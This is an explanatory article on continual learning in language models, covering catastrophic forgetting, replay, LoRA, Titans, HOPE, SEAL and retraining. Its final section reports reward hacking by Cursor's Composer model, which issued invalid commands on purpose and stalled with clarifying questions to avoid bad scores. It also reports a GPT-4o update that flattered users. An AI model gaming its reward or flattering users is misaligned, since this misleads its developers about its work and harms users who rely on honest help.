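The method also worked on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, when the researchers trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on science and general-knowledge questions. To get replay data, the researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced texts such as the start of a report on a medical trial and an essay about Cinderella. They then penalized any change in the model's next-token probabilities on these texts, which almost completely prevented forgetting.

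Replay can also increase forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained the model to predict text from another model's training data, it forgot more than it did without replay. They suggest this was because the text was itself new material for the model to learn. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the same text worked well.

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it slows training. In these experiments, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of training steps, and the benefit shrank as the rate fell. Replay let the researchers train quickly with a high rate and still avoid most forgetting.

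### Protecting important weights

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which needs no old examples while the model learns a new task. After task A, the developer records the weights and estimates how important each one is for A. Training on B then minimizes:

loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after task A, λ sets the strength of the protection, and Fᵢ is the weight's importance. Importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's answers to A are to small changes in the weight. In the two-weight model, this is the square of the weight's input, so both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, training minimizes:

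½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (2, 1), because task B pulls w₁ towards 3 while the penalty pulls it equally hard towards 1. The model now fails both tasks, since it outputs 3 for A instead of 2, and 2 for B instead of 3.

Changing λ only shifts error between the tasks, because A's error is 2/(1 + λ) and B's is 2λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 2. The method misses (3, −1) because it protects each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising w₁ doesn't affect A's error if w₂ falls by the same amount.

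The full Fisher matrix would capture this relationship. Its penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which has the same effect as replaying A's example and leads to (3, −1). But the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about a quintillion for a model with a billion weights, so developers normally use the diagonal form, which has one number per weight.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that the diagonal form could help a single network learn a series of Atari games, though it did not perform as well as separate networks trained on each game. Results on other problems have been worse. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) describes a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits, two new digits at a time. Elastic weight consolidation reduced average forgetting from 39 to 28 percentage points, but it also interfered with learning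 the new digits. Final accuracy was 41%, compared with 50% for ordinary training and 69% for training that replayed a small store of examples.

Hou and colleagues describe another family of methods, which changes the direction of each update. In the two-weight model, B's example pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0). Subtracting the part that would change A's answer leaves (½, −½), which raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. Training in this direction reaches (3, −1) without changing A's answer at any point. However, each task uses up some of the available directions, and this small model has none left after A and B.

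### Adding weights to a frozen model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Suppose that one layer has a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in total. LoRA replaces W with

W + BA

where A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together A and B contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W, which makes them cheap to train and store. Transformer compares the memory each adapter needs to a short iPhone video.

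An adapter's small size limits how much it can change a model. Matrix A reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back into 4,096, so the adapter's entire effect on the layer must pass through 8 numbers. A developer can use more than 8, but the adapter then has more numbers to train and store. *Transformer* likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. A note works for a small correction, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take too many notes.

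An adapter also doesn't prevent forgetting while it is switched on. In the two-weight model, an adapter that adds 2 to w₁ solves B but breaks A, as ordinary training does, but the developer can get A back by switching the adapter off. A company could keep one adapter for each magazine's house style, but the system would have to select the right one, and an article that needed two could cause problems.

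Experiments disagree about whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when the adapter is on. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, found that it does. But when Marek and colleagues trained a model of 205 million weights on mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more. They argue that a method preserves old knowledge only if something in its training rewards doing so, and that limiting the size of the change doesn't.

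### Do larger models forget less?

A larger model should help when the problem is a lack of capacity. Suppose the two-weight model also has to learn task C, with input (0, 1) and target 5. C requires w₂ = 5, but A and B together require w₂ = −1, so no pair of weights solves all three. Replaying all three examples leads to the compromise weights (1, 3), where every answer is off by 2.

Marek and colleagues found the same limit in real networks. They note that language models can typically store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A model with six million weights was nearly full after they trained it on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with its old predictions protected. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without this loss. Among models that were equally good before fine-tuning,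 larger ones forgot less, but replay made a bigger difference than size. Training a fairly small model on an enormous amount of text, as some companies do to make models cheap to run, leaves it less room to learn anything new.

Larger models can also seem to forget less partly because they have received less new training for their size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting in Pythia, a family of open models, fell from 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million weights to 0.10 nats in one with 12 billion. A nat is a unit of loss. A rise of 3.1 nats means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls to about a twenty-second of what it was, while a rise of 0.10 nats means a fall of about 10%. But the largest models had received little new training for their size. The paper describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent", because it appeared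 when large models were trained on more new text.

*A Deafening Silence* traces much of the damage to tokens that never occur in the new data. Each training step raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the scores of the others. If the new text is entirely in English, for instance, the scores of distinctively French words fall a little at every step. A change to the training algorithm that required no extra computation removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models. The researchers recommend adding replay to deal with the rest.

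Other experiments have had mixed results. Hou and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights, possibly because the larger models had more ability to lose. They also cite models with 405 million and 10 billion weights that needed only a small amount of replay and a carefully chosen learning rate to learn from large new collections of text with almost no damage.

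In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models on 12 benchmarks before and after the kinds of training that developers use in practice. An average score can hide forgetting, since a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both times may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. The researchers therefore counted the questions each model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses.

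They mostly found low to moderate forgetting, much less than earlier research on continual learning would suggest. Larger models generally forgot less. Performance fell most on questions about culture and general knowledge, while it often improved on mathematics. Some apparent losses were superficial. A model trained further on code might answer a question about the US president and then add lines of code, which made its answer hard to extract. Hou and colleagues describe similar "spurious forgetting", in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task.

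### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers written by someone else, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot model with seven billion weights to pick up a can. They used dozens of training settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Supervised fine-tuning consistently damaged old skills as the model improved at the new task, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

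A simple example shows the difference. A model has to name an even number, and any even number is correct. Before training, it answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd number otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers. In the ideal case, they keep their proportions and rise to about 83% and 17%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples whose answer is always "8" pushes "8" towards 100%. Both models end up always correct, but the second has changed much more. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much:

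KL divergence = Σ new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

This gives 0.51 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. They tested this most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognize digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, then checked how well it still recognized clothing. A version of KL divergence that averages over the old model's probabilities accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 58% at most, which fits the two-weight model, where the smaller change caused the damage. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

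The researchers then tested why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. A version that reinforced correct answers but didn't penalize wrong ones caused about as little forgetting as the full method. A method that penalized wrong answers taken from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. So the advantage comes from training on the model's own answers. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to answer.

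But KL divergence on the new task can't be the whole explanation. In the two-weight model, (3, 1) and (3, −1) give the same answer to B, yet only one of them ruins A. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, and they didn't test models as large as the leading commercial ones. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from supervised and reinforcement training in the models they examined. Those models differed in their data and in how long they had trained, so the comparison is less controlled, but it is closer to what developers do.

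Reinforcement learning is also limited as a way to learn on the job because it can strengthen only answers the model sometimes gives. It could lead an assistant to write captions in an editor's preferred style more often, but the assistant is very unlikely to guess the rule about agency credits, so somebody has to tell it. Some self-training methods are meant to supply such information while still training the model on its own answers.

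### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gets worse at learning new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In a 2023 version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. The researchers tested the network only on the pair it had just studied, so the drop was not caused by forgetting old pictures.

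This happens partly because some units stop responding. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If training pushes the weights so far that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Its gradient is also 0, so gradient descent can't adjust its weights to make it respond again. Other units may come to do nearly the same thing as one another, which leaves the network with less variety to build on.

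Continual backpropagation, which the same researchers developed, replaces a few of the least useful units at regular intervals. It estimates how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network, then gives the weakest ones new random input weights. It sets their output weights to zero, so the new units don't affect the network's answers until training changes those weights. Ordinary training randomizes weights only at the start, and Sutton says the variety this provides gradually gets used up. In the experiments, networks trained with continual backpropagation remained able to learn through thousands of tasks.

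### Is forgetting curable?

Replacing units preserves the ability to learn, but it doesn't by itself protect old knowledge. But Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and his Oak Lab co-founder, Khurram Javed. He would combine new units with a separate learning rate for every weight. The network would learn these rates from experience, and most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that ought to change.

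The two-weight model shows why he needs both parts. Separate learning rates alone can't move the weights to (3, −1), because w₂ has a gradient of zero on task B whatever its rate. But suppose the network gains a new unit that outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0 for task A and 1 for task B. If w₁ has a tiny learning rate and the new unit's output weight has a large one, training on B raises the new weight to about 2 and leaves the others close to (1, 1). The model then answers 2 to A and 3 to B. This unit suits the tasks perfectly, but a real network would have to find useful units by trying random ones.

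Javed says that to use these algorithms, developers would have to train a new language model from the start rather than adapt an existing one, so that it could learn its learning rates along with everything else. He and Sutton hope to produce much better continual learning within a couple of years. They base their confidence on a plausible approach and on results from much smaller networks. Training a large language model this way would be a far more convincing test.

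Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is more doubtful about the field's progress. He told Transformer that a widely praised new architecture from Google probably just made models "forget a little bit less". He also thinks a system would need much more than a good memory to learn as people do. It would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, whereas current methods rely on people to prepare the data. He adds that when several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake.

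Even if Sutton is right about forgetting, Liu could still be right about the larger problem. In the two-weight model, someone has already labeled the tasks and supplied the correct answers. But when an editor restores a photographer's name without comment, the assistant has to recognize the correction as something to learn before any algorithm can store it safely.

### Where continual training already works

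Narrow systems avoid much of this difficulty because people can specify in advance what the system should predict and what counts as a mistake. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) applied their earlier method at the engineering company Bosch to predictive maintenance, which uses data from machines to judge when they will need attention. Factories often can't keep all their old data for retraining because there is too much of it or company rules forbid it.

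The method reconstructs old examples from the network's weights and replays them. It relies on a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, training leaves a network's weights close to a weighted sum of its gradients on the training examples. In the two-weight model, the gradient of the output is the input. The weights after task A are (1, 1), which point in the same direction as A's input, so a developer who had lost the data could infer that input from the weights. The model's answer for that input, 2, is used as the target. Replaying this reconstructed example while training on B leads to weights of (3, −1).

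In real networks, the program starts with random inputs and adjusts them until their gradients add up to the weights. In the 2024 digit experiments, this raised final accuracy from 50% to 73% and reduced forgetting from 39 to about 15 percentage points. On a harder set of small color photographs, accuracy rose only from 16% to 20%. Janetzky and colleagues also report large gains at Bosch, both on a stored dataset from a high-volume precision-machining process and on data streaming from machines. The method raises a privacy concern, since a company that deletes its old records may still have recoverable versions of some of them in its model's weights.

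*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested programs that watch a robot and predict whether it is about to fail. After the robot switched to a new task, a frozen program was about as good as chance at ranking failures above successes. A program that kept learning was no better in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 against the frozen program's 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. It also did better than a program that started afresh at each switch, so some of its older experience was still useful. However, the frozen programs were better on the original task.

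Replay can also help small language models. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a model with two billion weights in stages to turn plain-language requests into settings for a computing platform. Without replay, the model forgot much of what it had learned in earlier stages. With replay, which requires storing old examples, it performed almost as well as a model trained on all the stages together. The platform checked every output before acting on it, which would be much harder to do for an assistant that writes letters or advises a manager.

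*CARE* (2026) describes the closest of these systems to learning on the job, a customer-service model with 31 billion weights for a food-delivery company. The company updated the model five times using its failures with real customers. Its rate of bad cases fell below that of the system it was meant to replace, and customers became as satisfied with it as with that system. Before the model learned from a complaint, a review established what had gone wrong and whether the model was responsible. Faults in other parts of the service were sent for repair instead.

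## Which methods let a model change its weights as it works?

The company that developed CARE chose which complaints its model would learn from and when to retrain it. Researchers are also developing models that update their own weights during use. The methods differ in which weights change, what the model learns from, and whether the change remains after the task ends.

### Learning while reading

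In its simplest form, test-time training treats the user's text as training data. The model predicts each token before reading it, compares the prediction with the actual token and takes a step of gradient descent:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × gradient of the error on token t

Ordinary training uses the same rule, but here the model applies it to material someone has just supplied, such as a contract or code. By the end, the weights store some of what the model has read.

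Language researchers tried updating a model's weights as it reads years ago, under the name dynamic evaluation. Ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, and these may not be the weights that improve quickly after a few updates. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) address this by including the updates in pretraining. The model updates its weights as it reads each training text, and the training program then adjusts the starting weights, W₀, to lower the average error over the course of the text. In a small trial on networks without attention, updating an ordinarily pretrained network barely helped, while updating one pretrained with this method worked almost as well as full attention.

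The full version updates its weights about once every 1,000 tokens and uses attention only for the latest 8,000. The updates change certain layers in the last quarter of the network, each paired with a frozen layer that preserves what the model learned in pretraining. The largest model had three billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Even with 128,000 tokens of context, it predicted the text of books slightly better than a model of the same size with full attention, and it read that context 2.7 times as fast.

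However, the self-updating model was very bad at exact recall. When the researchers hid a code in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time and the self-updating model 6% of the time. The self-updating model's attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, which are about 6% of the text, so it seems to have found the code only when the code was in that part. Tandon and colleagues explain that the method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant. An assistant that uses this method might learn an author's style from a manuscript but get a contract number wrong.

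Training was also 3.4 times slower than with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, which matters because developers do most pretraining on short texts. The weights also reset to W₀ for each new text, so the editor's assistant would have lost Monday's updates by Friday. Keeping the updates might help. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's control system trained itself on video of its workstation and improved much more when the researchers never reset it.

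A model can also use test-time training to practice for a single problem. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a 2026 paper, applied reinforcement learning to an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights while it worked on a single research problem. One result was code for graphics processors that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Changing weights during a task can therefore work in a fairly large model, at least when a program can score every attempt. But the method was meant to find one excellent solution, and the experiment did not test whether the model had become better at its next task.

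### Titans: a memory that responds to surprise

Google's Titans design adds a small second network, the memory M, to a model with ordinary attention over recent text. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, have the model turn each token into a key kₜ and a value vₜ, as attention does. The memory tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is the squared difference:

error = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

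Two equations then update the memory's weights:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ × gradient of the error

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

- **Surprise.** The gradient is large when the memory's output was far from the right value, so unexpected information changes the memory most. θₜ sets the size of the change.
- **Momentum.** The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries over part of the previous change. If a letter announces that a picture agency has canceled its contract, the next sentence may contain only an unsurprising date, but the date still matters.
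- **Decay.** αₜ is the fraction of the old memory that the model erases at each step. At 0 it keeps everything, and at 1 it starts afresh.

The model computes all three settings from the current token, having learned during training how to choose them.

The earlier example with the rule "double the first number, triple the second, and add the results" shows why surprise helps. Suppose the memory is a pair of weights that starts at (0, 0), with no momentum or decay and θ = ½. The key (1, 0) with value 2 changes the weights to (2, 0), and the key (0, 1) with value 3 changes them to (2, 3). For the third key, (1, 1), the memory already outputs the right value, 5, so the surprise rule leaves the weights unchanged and the answer to the query (2, 1) stays at 7. Linear attention added the third example anyway, which raised its answer to that query from 7 to 22.

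Decay frees up space but also weakens what the model has stored. If α were 0.1 for the third example, the weights would shrink to (1.8, 2.7) and the answer would fall to 6.3. At that rate, only about half a percent of a memory would be left after 50 tokens, so the model has to learn to keep α close to 0 when it reads something worth remembering.

The experiments used models with 170 million to 760 million weights, trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens. In one test, models had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. The best version of Titans found it 95% of the time, while three competing designs with compressed memories never did. Removing momentum from the memory lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing decay instead lowered it to 85.6%.

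Other researchers have found these results hard to check. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which describes an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. Tandon and colleagues tested a memory they describe as similar in construction, and it found a code hidden in 16,000 tokens only 43% of the time. Their model and training were different, so this doesn't refute the Titans result, but good recall may depend on details of the design.

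Titans also loses everything it has memorized when a developer clears its memory for a new context. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up paper, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training" because typically no learning or skill carries over to the next context. If continual learning requires lasting changes, Titans used this way has a better context window but doesn't learn continually.

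### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, start from the observation that a standard language model has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the layers that store knowledge from pretraining never change after it. Their alternative is a chain of blocks, each with its own update interval C. A block adds up the gradients from its last C tokens and then changes all at once:

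- **every C tokens:** new weights = old weights − sum of (η × gradient) over the last C tokens
- **otherwise:** new weights = old weights

If the three blocks updated every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, they would change 16 times, four times and once, respectively, while the model read 8,192 tokens. The fast block could learn the names in today's article while the slow one gradually learned the magazine's style. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still have it, and training can connect the blocks so that the knowledge returns to the fast block.

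This should delay forgetting but doesn't remove the cause. In the two-weight model, training on task B ruined task A because nothing in B's data protected A. A slow block that sees only B for long enough will forget A for the same reason. Dorovatas and colleagues also consider Nested Learning and test-time training prone to catastrophic forgetting. They add that a separate memory network, as in Titans, moves the problem to another part of the system.

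HOPE, the model built on these ideas, combines the chain of blocks with a version of Titans that also generates its own learning targets. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training, it averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard model. Those scores show that the design works as a language model, but they provide little evidence of whether it can learn continually.

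In two more relevant experiments, the researchers converted versions of Meta's Llama 3 with three and eight billion weights by assigning different update speeds to their existing layers, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned to sort text into categories that were introduced gradually, including 150 kinds of customer request. They were more accurate than both the same Llama models using in-context learning and models protected by elastic weight consolidation.

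In the other experiment, models had to learn to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. In-context learning worked for each language separately but did much worse when the model studied both in sequence. A version of HOPE with three extra memory levels almost matched the results in-context learning achieved on the separate languages. This does test whether a model can keep an old skill while gaining a new one, though a sequence of two languages is very short.

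HOPE's compressed memory also loses exact details. HOPE retrieved a long random identifier from 16,000 tokens 25% of the time, compared with 41% for a standard model. A HOPE variant that kept full attention did about as well as the standard model.

Bing Liu was referring to HOPE when he told Transformer that Google was probably just making models forget a little less. He said that the idea was already around and was not a breakthrough. The experiments support part of his criticism, because they measured how well HOPE retained and used text but not whether it could learn a new skill in a real workplace. The roboticist Chris Paxton pointed to HOPE's size, which seemed to him to leave it "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". It has 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, against an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The converted Llama models narrow that gap a little, but even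 the larger one has less than a hundredth of the weights estimated for Gemini. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

### Models that write their own training material

A student who rewrites lecture notes often learns more than one who rereads them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, apply this idea in a method called SEAL, which trains a model to write good study material for itself:

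1. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", such as lists of facts that follow from it.
2. For each self-edit, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on that material, using a low-rank adapter.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that helped most.

The researchers tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Without the passage, the model answered 32.7% of questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's own list of implications raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, the model's lists had improved enough to raise accuracy to 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% from lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model was fine-tuned on 200 passages together, it scored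 43.8%.

Rewriting probably helps because a network trained on a sentence may learn to repeat it without being able to use the fact it states. For example, the models in *The Reversal Curse* learned that A composed B but couldn't say who composed B. A list of implications can state the fact in both directions. But SEAL is still a poor substitute for saved text when the task is to look something up. The researchers chose passages that the model could understand well in its context window, so saving the text and showing it again would probably have worked better.

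The other SEAL experiment used grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and a model with one billion weights. In each self-edit, the model chose how to flip, rotate or resize the example grids to make more training data, and which learning rate to use. The success rate was 72.5% with SEAL, 20% with self-edits from a model that hadn't been trained to write them, and 0% with in-context learning alone. But the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that such a small model could solve with the right settings.

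SEAL's weight changes can last, unlike those of Titans, so forgetting becomes a problem. When the model learned a stream of passages one by one, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of testing five self-edits for each of 50 passages would take four to six hours if the tests ran one at a time.

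SEAL also needs questions with known answers to test which self-edits work, and an editor's correction doesn't come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. Hou and colleagues describe TTRL, a method that needs no known answers because it generates several solutions to a problem and rewards the most common one. This can make a model more consistent when it is usually right. But if an assistant wrongly cuts the photographer's name in seven attempts out of ten, TTRL would teach it to cut the name every time.

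*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues this line of work with Qwen3-8B. It notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or improves the model's harness. But both this paper and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and settings, because a wider range is hard to build and evaluate.

### Moving context into the weights

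Context distillation starts with something the model can already do when it has the right text. Suppose that an assistant follows a magazine's style guide well when the guide is in its context window. A developer uses this assistant as the teacher and trains a second copy, the student, which sees the article but not the guide. Training minimizes the difference between their next-token probabilities:

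loss = KL divergence(teacher with guide, student without guide)

If the teacher gives "per cent" a probability of 98% and the student gives it 10%, training raises the student's probability. Eventually the student edits as though it had the guide. This teaches the model to apply the guide, whereas fine-tuning on the guide's text might only teach it to recite the rules. But the student also copies the teacher's mistakes.

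Several newer methods let the model learn from its own wording, which should reduce forgetting for the reason that Shenfeld and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. In one form of self-distillation, the model rewrites each training answer in its own style before training on it. Hou and colleagues report that this helps preserve both general abilities and safety training. In a 2026 paper, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues had the model write its own answers, with a copy that could see a good example acting as the teacher. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

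Another method, SKILL0, applies the idea to agents. The agent first builds a library of written skills, and training then gradually moves them into its weights. This is close to the "notes first, weights later" design that Dorovatas and colleagues propose.

A trained context cache is a compromise between weights and context. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a small set of keys and values to replace the full set stored for every token in a document, using practice conversations that the model generates about the document. These caches matched in-context learning on long documents while using 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 16 gigabytes that Llama 3 8B needs for 128,000 tokens would shrink to about 0.4 gigabytes. A system can load the cache for one magazine and unload it for the next, so the model keeps its older abilities. However, the core model stays frozen and gains no general skill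 from the caches.

Sparse memory updates change only a tiny part of the model. Some networks contain a memory layer, a large table of trainable entries, and use just a few of those entries for each token. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta trained only the entries that the network uses heavily for a new fact but rarely for ordinary text. In the two-weight model, this would be like finding a third weight that matters for task B but not for task A.

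After the model learned new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with a low-rank adapter and only 11% with sparse updates. This is one of the clearest reductions in forgetting from any of these methods. But the tests measured recall of facts, and facts may be easier to confine to a few entries than a skill such as judging the length of a paragraph. Dorovatas and colleagues expect forgetting to remain a problem with sparse updates too.

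### Large models and long series

A model that learns on the job would have to change its weights hundreds of times and still do its early tasks well. The main experiments were much smaller:

| Method | Largest model that learned | What it learned in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on text | 3 billion weights | One text of up to 128,000 tokens |
| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | About 120 billion | One research problem |
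| Titans | 760 million | One long text |
| HOPE | 8 billion | Two languages, or up to 150 categories |
| SEAL | 7 billion | A stream of short passages |

None of these experiments combined a large model with a long and varied series of tasks. CARE came closer in some ways, with 31 billion weights and five updates from real customers, but people managed the updates and the model did only one kind of work.

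Small experiments can still reveal a good method, and forgetting may be easier to control in a larger model with spare capacity. But errors can build up over many updates. If each update damaged just 1% of what remained of an old skill, the model would lose about 5% of the skill after five updates and 63% after a hundred. A test with two languages could easily miss this cumulative loss.

### Why monthly retraining is different

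A company can also use its customers' sessions to train the next version of a model. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a blog post, gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic collecting successful Claude Code sessions and releasing a retrained model every month. The post argues that this would improve the model's general understanding of the world but not its knowledge of its current situation, which exists only in its context.

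Timing is the obvious difference. If an editor explains the rule about agency photos on June 3 and the captions go to press that afternoon, a model released on July 1 comes too late to help. Faster retraining would shorten the delay, but everyone would still share the same weights. Tandon and colleagues point out that a chatbot retrained every hour on news from around the world is the same for every user at any moment. If one magazine requires photo credits and another forbids them, the shared model can't satisfy both without further instructions.

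Learning during a task also changes what the learner experiences next. Suppose a programmer discovers on Tuesday that a software library gives wrong results. She stops using it, and on Wednesday she runs into a new problem and learns from that too. A model that is retrained monthly may keep making Tuesday's mistake for the rest of the month unless its notes prevent it. The company then collects a month of data about that mistake but none about the problems the model would have met after correcting it.

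Calling retraining a "bandaid", as the post does, seems too harsh, because retraining can combine lessons from thousands of users and the developer can test the result before releasing it. When a programming language gets a new version, retraining may work better than having every copy of the model learn the changes alone. It also produces lasting changes, which Titans and test-time training on text normally don't.

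A company could combine the two by keeping each day's corrections in context and training them into each customer's adapter overnight, but it would have to store and run separate weights for every customer.

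## What else stands in the way of learning after deployment?

Even if researchers solved catastrophic forgetting, developers would still have to work out what a model should learn from its work and how to pay for running different weights for different customers. They would also have to protect customers' data and check that the updated model was still safe.

### What should a model learn from one remark?

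Games and benchmarks provide a score, but feedback at work is usually vaguer. Suppose an assistant makes 30 changes to a magazine's profile of an architect, and the editor replies, "It's lost something." The assistant may have cut a joke the editor loved, or the changes may have flattened the writer's voice together even though no single one was wrong. The editor may also have caused the problem by asking for 150 fewer words. Three weeks later, readers write in to praise the article.

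Researchers call the problem of working out which decisions led to a good or bad result credit assignment. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning barely attempts it. It turns the editor's remark into one number and applies that number to the whole answer:

change in weights = η × (score − usual score) × gradient of the answer's log-probability

If the score is lower than usual, all 30 changes become less likely, even if 29 of them were good. Over many articles these errors tend to cancel out, because good changes also appear in articles that editors like. But this can take a lot of feedback. Suppose that cutting jokes raises the share of articles that editors complain about from 10% to 12%. By a statistical rule of thumb, detecting this difference reliably takes about 3,900 articles in which the assistant cut a joke and 3,900 in which it didn't. An editor who handles one article each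 working day would take about 30 years to handle that many. A company with 100,000 such customers might have enough data in a day, but it would learn what editors dislike on average, which may not be what this editor dislikes.

A human assistant would probably reread the article, guess that the problem was the joke, and ask. A language model can do this too, and a good guess would save thousands of training examples. But training on a wrong guess teaches the model a false lesson.

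### Learning to please the grader

The company behind the coding tool Cursor has tried training a model on live user feedback on a large scale. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. In an A/B test with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are useful but modest, and the feedback is so noisy that the method needs large batches of data to make progress.

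Composer also learned to get better scores without doing better work, which is called reward hacking. At first, the company discarded examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. An assistant that asked the magazine editor about the joke might be showing good judgment, or it might have learned that asking is safer than editing.

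Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done. That seems right for code that has to run, but people can reward a model for telling them what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it.

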